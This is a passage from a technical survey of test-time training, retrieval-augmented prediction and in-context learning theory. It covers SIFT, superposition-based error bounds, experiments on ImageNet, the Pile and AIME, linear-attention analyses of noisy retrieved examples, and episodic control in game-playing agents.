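Here $k(x,x)$ is the query's similarity to itself, $\mathbf{k}$ lists its similarities to the chosen passages, $K$ holds the similarities among those passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value used in most of the experiments, the uncertainty in the example starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after one passage about the year. Adding a second passage about the year lowers it only to 0.36, while adding the passage about the river lowers it to 0.01.

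Hübotter and colleagues prove that this uncertainty bounds the error of a simplified model whose scores are linear in the embeddings. The bound includes a factor that grows with the square of the vocabulary size, so it is far too loose to predict real errors. In practice, the uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.4 with the language model's loss, which was enough to help decide when to stop training.

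The experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 50 gradient steps per text. Each score is the model's loss after test-time training, as a percentage of its loss without it.

| Type of text | Nearest neighbours | SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| All of the Pile | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| NIH grant abstracts | 84.9 | 53.8 |
| US patents | 80.3 | 62.9 |
| GitHub code | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| Wikipedia | 66.3 | 62.7 |
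| Web pages | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 64.0 |

Training 50 times on the single closest text raised the loss to 133% of the original, so redundancy can make predictions worse. The figure for grant abstracts is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.9 points, but the overall improvement is clear. On a small sample of the test set, the 3.8-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 with SIFT also outperformed the 14-billion-parameter version without test-time training.

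### More concepts than dimensions

None of this explains why a model should benefit from more training on examples it has already trained on. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose that even large models are underparameterised, since making them larger still improves their predictions. Training such a model involves trading accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. A short update can improve its prediction for the current input by giving up accuracy on the rest.

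Their theory builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in their internal vectors. Let $\Phi(x)$ be a list of $d_1$ numbers that gives the strength of every possible concept in an input $x$. At most $s$ of them are nonzero, because a photograph of a dog on grass involves few of the things that photographs can show. The correct answer is a weighted sum of these concepts:

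$$f^*(x) = \langle \Phi(x), w_* \rangle.$$

The model computes a shorter vector of features, $\Psi(x)$, with $d_2$ coordinates, because it doesn't have access to $\Phi(x)$. If $d_2$ is much smaller than $d_1$, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. This overlap is called superposition, and it means that changing the weights to suit one concept also changes the predictions for others.

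The smallest example has two concepts and one feature. Suppose each input contains one concept, the correct answer is always 1, and the feature is randomly set to 1 or −1 for each concept. If both concepts get the same sign, one weight gives the right answer for both. If the signs differ, a weight that gives 1 for one concept gives −1 for the other, so the best single weight is 0, with a squared error of 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected squared error is 1/2. But a model fitted only to inputs that share the test input's concept needs to match only one sign, so it can make no error.

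Hübotter and colleagues prove that in the general version of this example, with random feature vectors, the global model's expected error is

$$1 - \frac{d_2}{d_1}.$$

With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, that is 0.875, hardly better than always answering 0. The example shows how interference works, but it is very artificial. Adding a constant term to the global model or averaging the neighbours' answers would solve it completely.

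### The error bound

The main theorem covers a local linear model fitted to the $k$ neighbours of a test input. Besides sparse concepts of limited size and labels with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it assumes that:

- Inputs with similar features also have similar concepts.
- A single rule that uses only $s'$ concepts, a number of the same order as $s$, is nearly right for the whole neighbourhood.
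- Within the neighbourhood, the features are a fixed linear mixture of the concepts and retain enough information to express that rule.
- The fit finds a rule that uses at most $s'$ concepts.
- The neighbours are varied enough to tell such rules apart.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampling of the data, the expected squared error on the test input is then at most

$$\sigma^2 + \left(|\mathcal{E}_{\text{inherent}}| + |\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}|\right)^2, \qquad
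\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}^2 \le C s' \left(\frac{\sigma^2 \log\big(d_1/(s'\delta)\big)}{k} + \eta_{\text{spa}} + \eta_{\text{rep}}\right).$$

The first $\sigma^2$ is noise in the test label itself, which no method can predict. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{inherent}}$ is the error of the best available sparse rule at the test input. The two $\eta$ terms measure how far a sparse rule falls short across the neighbourhood and how much the features lose, and $C$ collects the remaining constants. The proof has four steps:

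1. The fitted rule matches the neighbours' labels at least as well as the best sparse rule does. Any difference between their predictions must come from fitting noise or from the part of the truth that the sparse rule misses.
2. Each rule uses at most $s'$ concepts, so they differ in at most $2s'$. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose those concepts grows only as $s' \log(d_1/s')$, which limits how well noise can imitate a real difference.
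3. Since the neighbours can tell sparse rules apart, rules with similar predictions must have similar weights.
4. Similar weights give similar predictions at the test input.

Without the $\eta$ terms, the error from noise is of order $\sigma^2 s \log(d_1/s)/k$. In the earlier example of 100 regions, fitting $p$ known parameters to $m$ points gave an error of $\sigma^2 p/m$. The extra factor of $\log(d_1/s)$ comes from not knowing which concepts matter.

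The features can also be few because random directions in $d_2$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among $d_1$ of them, the largest overlap is of order $\sqrt{\log(d_1)/d_2}$, so the features can preserve similarities between concepts when $d_2$ is only logarithmic in $d_1$. The theorem requires $d_2$ to be at least of order $s \log d_1$. Ignoring constants, that is about 138 features for 10 active concepts out of a million, and about 207 for 10 out of a billion. A global linear model cannot work with so few features, as the formula $1 - d_2/d_1$ shows.

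The most questionable assumption is that the fitted rule is sparse. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't enforce sparsity, and with 50 neighbours and 512 features, infinitely many rules usually fit equally well. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised procedure restricted to sparse rules.

### How this differs from smoothness

Basu and colleagues' bound relies on the answer changing slowly as the input moves away from its neighbours. In the newer theory, close neighbours can have different answers. For example, photographs of dogs on grass may have similar representations in the model and differ mainly in the dogs' coats, which distinguish the breeds. A vote among the neighbours does not use that difference, but a local linear model can learn to use the direction for "curly coat" rather than the one for "grass".

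The two theories overlap, because Basu and colleagues also assume that a simple class of functions works well near each query, and sparse linear rules could be that class. The newer theory adds a reason why a simple rule might exist, and its error bound has no exponential dependence on dimension. However, it assumes that $k$ sufficiently similar neighbours are available. If inputs vary in many independent ways, finding those neighbours could still take an enormous dataset, so the theory may not escape the curse of dimensionality.

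### Looking for the concepts

Nobody can observe a model's true concepts, so Hübotter and colleagues approximated them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a long list of directions and represents each vector as a combination of a few of them. They applied it to 512-dimensional image embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions. The autoencoder had 4,096 concepts and represented each ImageNet photograph with 16 of them.

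Training a linear classifier on the 50 nearest neighbours of each test photograph raised accuracy from 71.26% to 72.56% with features reconstructed by the autoencoder. A second version used the concepts directly and learned which ones to ignore. It reached 72.64% with about 40 of the roughly 180 concepts active in each neighbourhood. Using only the concepts active in the test photograph gave 71.51%, so the useful set has to be learned from the neighbours.

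These results support the assumption that a few concepts are enough near each input. The evidence that ordinary training finds a sparse rule by itself is weaker. Classifiers trained on features agreed with those trained on concepts for about 89% of photographs, which Hübotter and colleagues take as a sign that they learn equivalent rules. But they disagreed on about 11%, many times more than the 1.3-point gain that the theory is meant to explain.

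### Small gains on images

The main accuracy tests used the original CLIP embeddings for ImageNet and small convolutional networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only the last layer changed at test time. It had already been trained on the neighbours, so these gains are access benefits. The first row comes from a separate test of a deliberately small network with 50 features.

| Test | Before | After training on neighbours | Share of errors removed |
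|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very small network | 94.51% | 97.62% | 57% |
| MNIST, main test | 98.57% | 99.01% | 31% |
| ImageNet | 78.33% | 79.39% | 5% |

The gains are too large to be chance, because the standard errors are only about 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on MNIST. A gain of 1.06 points on 50,000 photographs is a net 530 more correct answers. The gains show that training on familiar examples can help without any new data, but they are much weaker evidence of why it helps.

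The best evidence for the theory is that larger models gained less from test-time training on MNIST, ImageNet and the Pile, as one would expect if they have more room to represent concepts separately. But larger models also make fewer errors, and gains from ordinary retrieval often shrink with size too. On MNIST, updating the whole network worked no better than updating only its last layer, which suggests that the update reweights existing features instead of creating new ones.

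A majority vote among the neighbours did worse than test-time training, and much worse on ImageNet with its 1,000 categories, so the neighbours' labels alone don't explain the result. A simple combination of the labels and the global model could still explain it, because test-time training starts from the global model and adds information from the neighbours, while the vote discards the global model. A fairer control would mix the vote with the global model's probabilities, as kNN-LM does. If that also gained a point on ImageNet, there would be little need for a theory of overlapping concepts.

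Three other results fit the theory less well:

- The ImageNet gain came from 600 neighbours, whereas the autoencoder tests found sparse rules among only 50. The assumption of one sparse rule is harder to satisfy in a larger neighbourhood. With 50 neighbours, however, the bound promises little: for 16 active concepts out of 4,096, its noise term is already about $1.8\sigma^2$ before the constants. With 600 it is $0.15\sigma^2$.
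- If the model makes room by forgetting, a classifier trained for one input should do badly on others. On MNIST, ten such classifiers averaged only 36% on the full test set. On ImageNet they averaged 77.04%, barely below the original 78.33%, so the model gave up very little.
- Test-time training raised the average cross-entropy loss on ImageNet, which means that it gave the correct labels lower probabilities on the logarithmic scale even as it got more answers right. The researchers attribute this to noisy labels, because the loss fell on photographs that at least one of the two models classified correctly. That selection excludes the cases where both were wrong, including any where the update made the model more confident in its mistake.

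The theory is therefore a plausible explanation of a real effect, and the evidence for it is strongest in small models. On ImageNet the effect is one percentage point, which several explanations could account for.

### Practice problems and robot control

A model can also train on neighbours that are problems to solve. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) used SIFT to choose 1,000 tasks from about 265,000 by their relevance to a test. The model attempts each task 16 times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. The paper used reinforcement learning partly because training on expert solutions often lowered performance at first. The control was the same model trained on 1,000 tasks picked at random.

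| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Random tasks | Selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

Most of the gain on all four tests came from practice of any kind, and choosing relevant tasks added 2 to 9 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so even 9 points is fewer than three questions. With a newer 4-billion-parameter model, training on random tasks worked slightly better than training on relevant ones on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The specialised models did much worse on unrelated tests, as the idea of reallocating capacity predicts. These experiments mostly trained one model per test, but training a separate model for each AIME 2025 question worked at least as well.

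*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) trains a robot's controller for a few gradient steps on recorded experience that is relevant to the robot's current state and useful for its goal. It repeats this selection and training as the robot moves. Performance improved significantly on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The method selects for quality as well as similarity, so part of the gain may come from using better examples.

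Other recent methods train a model on material it generates itself. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that neighbours help when a model lacks capacity, while generated data helps when a problem is unlike anything in the training set. Their system trains on its own attempts at a single problem. Among other results, it produced a program for graphics chips that ran faster than any human competitor's. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) trains a model on several of its own lines of reasoning before it gives a final answer. Neither method retrieves neighbours, so their success is not evidence for the theory of local concepts.

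### The cost of a prediction

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 neighbours of 1,000 tokens each takes about $3\times10^{14}$ operations per query, roughly 25 times what Singh's model of the same size needed to read five passages. Each query also needs its own version of the weights, which makes it harder for a server to process many users' requests together. Training only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total, reduces the memory needed to store these versions.

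Finding the neighbours takes less time than training on them. Hardt and Sun spread their index over 180 servers and needed 1.35 seconds per query, and SIFT's selection step took less than 5% longer than an ordinary nearest-neighbour search. Stopping after 20 neighbours cuts the training by more than half and keeps most of the gain. By contrast, Yuksekgonul and colleagues spent about $500 on each problem, which can be reasonable for a scientific discovery but not for a chatbot's answer.

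A developer can also do the local training in advance. In one MNIST experiment, Hübotter and colleagues divided the training images into clusters and trained a separate last layer for each. At test time, the system chose the layer for the nearest cluster. With enough clusters, accuracy approached that of test-time training, and each prediction required about as much computation as with the original model.

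## Retrieved examples in the context window: theories of benefit and harm

Most present systems put retrieved text in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The model can still behave as if it had learned from that text, and researchers have proved that very simple transformers can carry out part of a regression without any weight changes. That large language models do the same is a conjecture. Theories built on this idea explain fairly well why close examples help and why distant or conflicting ones hurt, although some of the harm they predict comes from their simplified models rather than from retrieval.

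### A regression step inside a transformer

If a prompt lists several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review, a language model will usually continue with a suitable label. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. When a retriever chooses examples similar to the new input, in-context learning resembles local learning, which fits a small model to the examples nearest each query.

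In one special case the connection is exact. Take a linear model that predicts $w^\top x$, start with $w = 0$, and make one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $N$ examples with squared loss. The prediction for a query $x$ is then

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^\top x)\, y_i.$$

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, compares the query $x$ with each example $x_i$ by computing $x_i^\top x$, then adds up the answers $y_i$ weighted by these products. A gradient step on the examples would lead to a prediction with the same sum, so a linear attention layer can make that prediction without taking the step.

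Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$ and the prompt contains two examples, $x = 0.8$ with answer 1.6 and $x = 1.2$ with answer 2.4. With $\eta = 1$, the prediction for $x = 1$ is $(0.8 \times 1.6 + 1.2 \times 2.4)/2 = 2.08$, close to the right answer of 2. A second step would bring it to 1.997, and stacked layers can carry out several steps.

*Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) proves that, under assumptions about the data, one layer of linear attention implements a gradient step of this kind, rescaled to suit the inputs. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to retrieval. Its predictor is $W_1x_1 + W_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes the query and $x_2$ is computed from the retrieved documents, and a single layer can take one gradient step on both matrices at once. Trained layers matched the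 construction almost perfectly on random linear tasks.

The match weakened when Li and colleagues added nonlinear layers and used real data. It stayed close on bicycle rental data whose features they had scaled to a fixed range, but was much worse on Californian house prices, which include extreme values. Li and colleagues offer the construction as a guide for designing systems, not as a literal account of what language models do. Basu and colleagues likewise leave open whether transformers perform local learning implicitly. Real transformers use the softmax and many nonlinear layers, and the passages in their context usually have no answer attached, so there is no obvious $y_i$ to fit.

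Li and colleagues also built a method on this idea. A small network takes a few worked examples and predicts the update that gradient descent would make to a set of added weights, which control how a frozen language model uses its passages. The method improved results across seven question-answering tests. But the update comes from a separate network trained for the purpose, so this improvement isn't evidence that the language model was already doing something similar.

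### Predictors that read the query and its neighbours together

Basu and colleagues' Theorem 3.4, with its trade-off over the radius, covers fitting a new model to each query. Their Theorem 4.1 is closer to prompting because it covers a single predictor, trained once to map a query and its labelled neighbours to an answer. This predictor is a kernel method, which compares inputs using a fixed similarity measure, and it uses the neighbours as a sample from the distribution of examples around the query.

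With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most of the order of

$$C_1\frac{1 + \log^{3/2}(\sqrt{2}\,n|\mathcal{Y}|)}{\sqrt{n}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{N}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, and all but a fraction $\delta/n$ of queries have at least $N$ neighbours. As the training set grows, the first and last terms vanish, but the middle one vanishes only if $N$ grows faster than $\log n$.

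The logarithm appears because the predictor sees each neighbourhood only through a sample, and the bound needs all $n$ samples to be accurate at once. Suppose the relevant property is the share of positive labels. A standard inequality, due to Hoeffding, limits the chance that a sample of $N$ labels misses the true share by more than $t$ to $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. The chance that any of the $n$ samples does so is at most $n$ times as large, and keeping that below $\delta$ takes

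$$N \ge \frac{\log(2n/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For $t = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 960 neighbours for a million training examples and 1,300 for a billion, so the retrieved set has to grow with the training set, but very slowly.

This is a condition for the bound to converge, but a predictor may do well with fewer neighbours. Many systems retrieve only five or ten passages, and the bound guarantees little for so few. The bound also limits only the gap between training and test performance, so it can't show that retrieval improves predictions. *C-RAG* (Kang et al., 2024) comes closer to showing this. It proves that retrieval lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the risk of bad output, provided that the retriever and the language model are both good enough.

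### When more examples stop helping

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, ask how many retrieved examples a linear attention layer can use. Its prompt holds $m$ random examples and $n$ retrieved ones. Each retrieved input equals the query plus a random offset of variance $\delta_i^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and its answer follows the same linear rule as the query's, with noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, noise in the examples adds

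$$m\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2\left[(1+\delta_i^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) + \mathrm{tr}(W^2) + \mathrm{tr}(W)^2\right]$$

to the expected squared error, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, then for $d = 20$ the noise in a very close retrieved example counts 22 times as much as the same noise in a random one. Retrieved inputs point the same way as the query, so attention gives them far more weight.

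The signal in a retrieved example gets this extra weight too, which is useful at first. Suppose training used prompts of 20 random examples with noise variance 1, and the coefficients of the linear rule vary with variance 1. The best $W$ is then cautious, and its average prediction is only 48% of the correct value. Adding retrieved examples that match the query exactly, for a query of typical length, has this effect:

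| Retrieved examples added | Average prediction as a share of the correct value | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 91% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 130% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 166% | 12.9 |

The first retrieved example halves the error, the second raises it somewhat, and with three the error is higher than with none. The problem is in the layer's training rather than the examples. The layer learned its weights from random examples and responds too strongly to close ones. This may be much less of a problem for a model trained with retrieved text.

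Errors are worse when lower-ranked examples lie further from the query, which Guo and colleagues model by letting $\delta_i^2$ grow in proportion to $i^q$. In one version, each example has either a small or a large amount of noise, and the chance of a large amount rises with distance, much as a lower-ranked passage is less likely to contain the answer. The error from noise then grows without limit as more examples are added if $q$ is above 1. The systematic error does so for any positive $q$, so there is always a point beyond which further examples do harm.

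The earlier example with $y = 2x$ shows the systematic error. Adding a third neighbour at $x = 3$, with the correct answer 6, changes the prediction for $x = 1$ to $(1.28 + 2.88 + 18)/3 = 7.39$. The error rises from 0.08 to 5.39 although the new, distant example is accurate. One gradient step of a fixed size overshoots when an input is large. A least-squares line through the origin would still give exactly 2, because least squares corrects for the size of the inputs.

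Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, prove two theorems about this contrast. They assume normally distributed inputs and a linear rule, and let both the offsets and the noise grow as $i^q$. The squared bias of an untrained attention layer then grows as $n^{2q}$, even if every retrieved example follows the right rule, while the error of least squares falls as $d/n$. In their simulations, weighting examples by reliability also made the attention layer stable. Whether a trained layer would learn such weights is an open question.

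The result for least squares is too optimistic for most real data. Distant inputs are more spread out, which makes a slope easier to estimate and offsets their extra noise, but this helps only if the same straight line holds at any distance. If the true relationship is curved, distant examples bias least squares too.

The main result in the same paper concerns fine-tuning, where the retrieved data changes the weights. A retriever picks one of several datasets, each with its own linear rule, and adds its $n$ examples to $m$ examples of the target task. Lad and Hao assume that fine-tuning ends at the least-squares solution. If the retriever picks a wrong dataset with probability $\pi$, and no rule differs from the target's by more than $\Delta$, the expected squared error is at most

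$$\sigma^2 + \frac{C_1\,d\,\sigma^2}{m+n} + C_2\,\pi\left(\frac{n\Delta}{m+n-d}\right)^2.$$

More data shrinks the second term, and the third comes from retrieving examples of the wrong task. When $\pi$ is small enough, retrieval beats both training on the target examples alone and training on all the data.

Guo and colleagues tested their theory on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with ATLAS and RAVEN, two language models built for retrieval. Retrieved question-and-answer pairs from the training set raised accuracy quickly, then lowered it beyond roughly 20 pairs on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. Wikipedia passages raised accuracy more slowly but kept helping up to about 40, the most they tried, so the experiments did not reach a limit for passages. Guo and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia is large enough to supply many relevant passages, while a training set soon runs out of similar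 questions.

### Irrelevant passages and the effect on each token

A retrieved passage can improve one word of an answer and spoil the next. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to separate the two effects. They treat the model as inferring a hidden concept from its input. The retrieved passages share one concept, $z^*$, and the model's own knowledge supplies others, $z$. The balance between them depends on

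$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z)\big)}_{\text{benefit}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid z^*)\big)}_{\text{detriment}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $p_R$ is the distribution of the retrieved text and $p$ is the model's. The benefit is large when the passages differ from what the model would have predicted from its training alone. The detriment is large when the model's distribution stays far from that of the passages even after the model has identified their subject.

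Neither quantity is easy to compute, so Xu and colleagues derive a simpler test. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with retrieval to two others: its probabilities without retrieval, and an estimate of what the passages alone would predict. Retrieval counts as beneficial if its prediction is closer to the passages than to the unaided model. For example:

| Source of the prediction | "Antwerp" | "Paris" |
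|---|---|---|
| Passages alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model with retrieval | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model alone | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.4 from the passages and 0.8 from the unaided model, so the test accepts "Antwerp". If the passages wrongly favoured "Paris", with all the numbers swapped, the test would accept "Paris". The test measures whether the prediction is closer to the passages or to the unaided model. Counting a large departure from the model's knowledge as a benefit assumes that the passages are close to the truth. The derivation also relies on several approximations, so it is better seen as a reasoned heuristic than as a proof about language models.

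The test works moderately well as a heuristic. The researchers collected tokens that the model got right only with retrieval or only without it, and used the test to predict which group each token belonged to. The test scored between 58 and 82 across three models and four datasets, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This was slightly better than measures of the model's confidence.

They also built Tok-RAG, which runs Llama 2 7B with and without passages and applies the test wherever the two versions disagree. To measure the effect of bad retrieval, they replaced some of the passages with irrelevant ones from the retriever's top ten.

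| Share of irrelevant passages | TriviaQA, ordinary retrieval | TriviaQA, Tok-RAG | SQuAD, ordinary retrieval | SQuAD, Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.9 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 40% | 76.2 | 81.3 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| 80% | 67.0 | 72.9 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| 100% | 43.8 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 12.8 |

Much of this fall comes from losing useful text. But when every passage was irrelevant, Tok-RAG still gained almost ten points on TriviaQA by sometimes using the unaided model's output, so the passages must have been overriding correct answers. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be less affected by irrelevant text.

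### Datastores that conflict with the task

A passage can be relevant and still give the wrong answer for the person asking. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, treat this as domain adaptation, in which a model learns from one distribution and makes predictions for another. Their learner retrieves the $n$ closest of $m$ labelled examples and takes a majority vote between two labels. The main theorem limits its excess error, meaning its error rate above the lowest achievable:

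$$\varepsilon + \frac{3C_\beta\lambda^2}{\kappa^{\beta+1}}\max\left\{2L\left(\frac{2n}{m}\right)^{\alpha},\ \sqrt{\frac{8(\beta+2)}{n}}\right\}^{\beta+1}.$$

It holds when $m$ is at least $2n$ and $n$ is not too small. The symbols express the assumptions:

- The datastore's labels may be unreliable for up to a share $\varepsilon$ of queries. For the rest, they favour the correct label at least $\kappa$ times as strongly as the target's own labels do.
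- Inputs of any kind that the task needs are at most $\lambda$ times rarer or more common in the datastore than in the task.
- Label probabilities change gradually from one input to the next. A larger $\alpha$ means a smoother change, and $L$ sets its scale.
- Few queries are close to a tie between the labels. A larger $\beta$ means fewer, and $C_\beta$ is a constant.

The first term in the maximum reflects the distance to the neighbours, and the second reflects random variation in the vote among the $n$ retrieved examples. With a large enough datastore, only the second matters, and the bound falls as $1/n$ if the labels don't conflict and $\beta = 1$.

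Random examples from the target task do much worse by this measure because few of them lie near the query. If $\alpha = 0.1$, which corresponds to a function of limited slope in ten dimensions, their bound falls only as $n^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many examples. Retrieval is still subject to the curse of dimensionality, but it needs the extra data in the datastore instead of the prompt. The datastore has to grow as $n^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$, here $n^6$, so doubling the number of retrieved examples takes a datastore 64 times as large.

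No amount of data removes the $\varepsilon$. Suppose a datastore is equally compatible with two tasks that agree everywhere except on a share $\varepsilon$ of queries, where they have opposite answers. Any method that uses only the datastore must give the same answers for both, so its average excess error over the two tasks is at least $\varepsilon/2$. Zhu and colleagues prove this as a general lower bound. A real language model can also use its own knowledge and instructions in the prompt, neither of which the theorem includes.

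Their test with language models was to predict how one particular person would rate the sentiment of a sentence. People disagreed on these ratings about 40% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B, a model released in 2026, received either random examples of that person's earlier ratings or the closest examples from a datastore. Retrieval was clearly better when the datastore held only that person's ratings. With 100 other people's ratings mixed in, it still did better than random examples as long as the prompt had at most 16 examples. With ratings from all 1,481 people, or only from others, retrieval got worse, and random examples from the right person eventually did better. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had the same problem.

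### What similarity search misses

Answering a question that takes several steps may require a passage that doesn't resemble the question. In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) give the example "Phobos should be classified as which type of body?" A retriever easily finds that Phobos orbits Mars, but it tends to miss the statements that Mars is a planet and that moons orbit planets, because neither mentions Phobos or classification.

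EntailmentBank is a set of science questions that each come with up to 25 statements, as many as 12 of which are needed to answer the question. Even when the retrievers were given the number of needed statements, the best one tested, Contriever, picked only 47% of them.

Too few coordinates in the embeddings are probably not the main reason. One coordinate can be too few. If three passages have embeddings −1, 0 and 1, every query ranks the middle one among its top two, so no query can return just the outer pair. But four coordinates are enough, in principle, to return any pair from a datastore of any size. Give passage number $t$ the embedding $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. For any two passages $a$ and $b$, the score $-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$ is highest at exactly those two, and apart from a constant it is a dot product with a suitable query vector. The practical difficulty is computing that vector from the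 question alone. For the Phobos question, the vector would have to reflect the answer's dependence on Mars before any passage about Mars had been retrieved.

The language models also made mistakes even when they had the right statements. Flan-T5-xxl, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 59.7 on word overlap with the correct answer when it received one sentence that stated the conclusion, but 51.8 when it had to combine the separate statements. Adding distracting statements to the necessary ones lowered a smaller Flan-T5's score by 8.7%, and using Contriever to choose five statements lowered it by 28.6%.

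*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a way to think about these two kinds of failure. It splits the error of in-context learning into the uncertainty that an ideal reader of the same context would still have and the extra error of the actual model. A missing statement adds to the first, and weak reasoning adds to the second. BehnamGhader and colleagues found both to be common. Contriever missed at least one necessary statement for almost 85% of 340 questions. The smaller Flan-T5 answered 19% of those questions correctly, and only 34% of the questions with no statement missing. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of missing statements, since questions that need few statements are easier both to retrieve for and to answer. The scoring was also harsh. In a sample of 50 answers that Flan-T5 gave with the conclusion in its context, 32% were correct but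 scored low because of their wording.

These models are far behind current ones, and searching in several steps now deals with part of the problem. That approach already helped GPT-3.5 in the 2022 experiments, but not Flan-T5, which wrote poor follow-up queries. *LiveBrowseComp* showed that much newer search agents still often fail to use the evidence they find.

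## Retrieval in decision-making agents

A retrieved passage helps a language model if it contains the right words. An agent that plays a game or moves a robot arm needs more from its datastore, because it outputs actions, and an action's value depends on what happens next. (WebGPT's search commands were actions too, but its judges rated the finished answers.) Retrieval has improved agents at video games and Go, and the Go experiment controls for parameters, computation and training data more strictly than most experiments on language. There is much less evidence that an agent can master a new task by looking up its own past attempts.

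### Matching by consequences

At each step, an agent observes a state, such as the image on a screen, and takes an action. It may then receive a reward. The return after step $t$ is the total reward until the end of the game or attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}\, r_T.$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $\gamma$ is a discount rate of at most 1, and $T$ is the step at which the attempt ends. Many agents learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and choose the action with the highest value.

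A datastore for such an agent holds states, the actions taken in them and the outcomes. The outcomes matter because the action stored with the closest state may have been a mistake. Similarity is also harder to judge than for text. Changing one stone on a Go board can turn a won position into a lost one. In the Atari game River Raid, the background scrolls, so two screens can differ in many pixels but have the same best move. A useful neighbour is therefore a state where each action has similar consequences to the same action in the current state.

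### Repeating the best past attempt

Episodic control means repeating whatever has worked best so far. Lengyel and Dayan argued in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007) that this can be a good strategy for an animal or a machine with very little experience. They simulated random decision trees with rewards at the ends of the branches. The episodic controller stored any sequence of actions that led to a better reward than expected, and followed it again from any state in the sequence. The controller they compared it with estimated every probability and reward and searched the tree for the best plan, but they added random errors to its calculations to represent limited time and working memory.

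The episodic controller did better than the planner at first, and its lead lasted longer in trees with more branches. With little data, the estimated values of different actions are close together, so small errors in the planner often change which action looks best. The planner later overtook the episodic controller, because the episodic controller hardly improved with more experience. Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the errors by hand, and a planner without errors did better than both. The simulation therefore shows that an early advantage is possible, but not how long it should last.

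Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into a game-playing agent. It keeps a table of the highest return that each action has ever led to in each state. After every game, it works backwards through the steps and updates the table:

$$Q^{\text{EC}}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \max\{Q^{\text{EC}}(s_t,a_t),\, R_t\}.$$

For a state that is not in the table, it averages the entries of the $k$ nearest states.

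Episodic control is faster than learning a value function. Suppose an agent finds a reward of 1 after ten steps, with no discounting. Episodic control records a return of 1 for all ten actions, so the agent can repeat the route immediately. The simplest form of Q-learning, a standard way to learn a value function, updates each action's value using the value of the state that follows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success raises the value of the tenth action to 0.1 and leaves the other nine at 0. The first action's value can't rise until the tenth success. Agents such as DeepMind's DQN speed this up by training repeatedly on stored experience, but each update still changes the network's weights only slightly.

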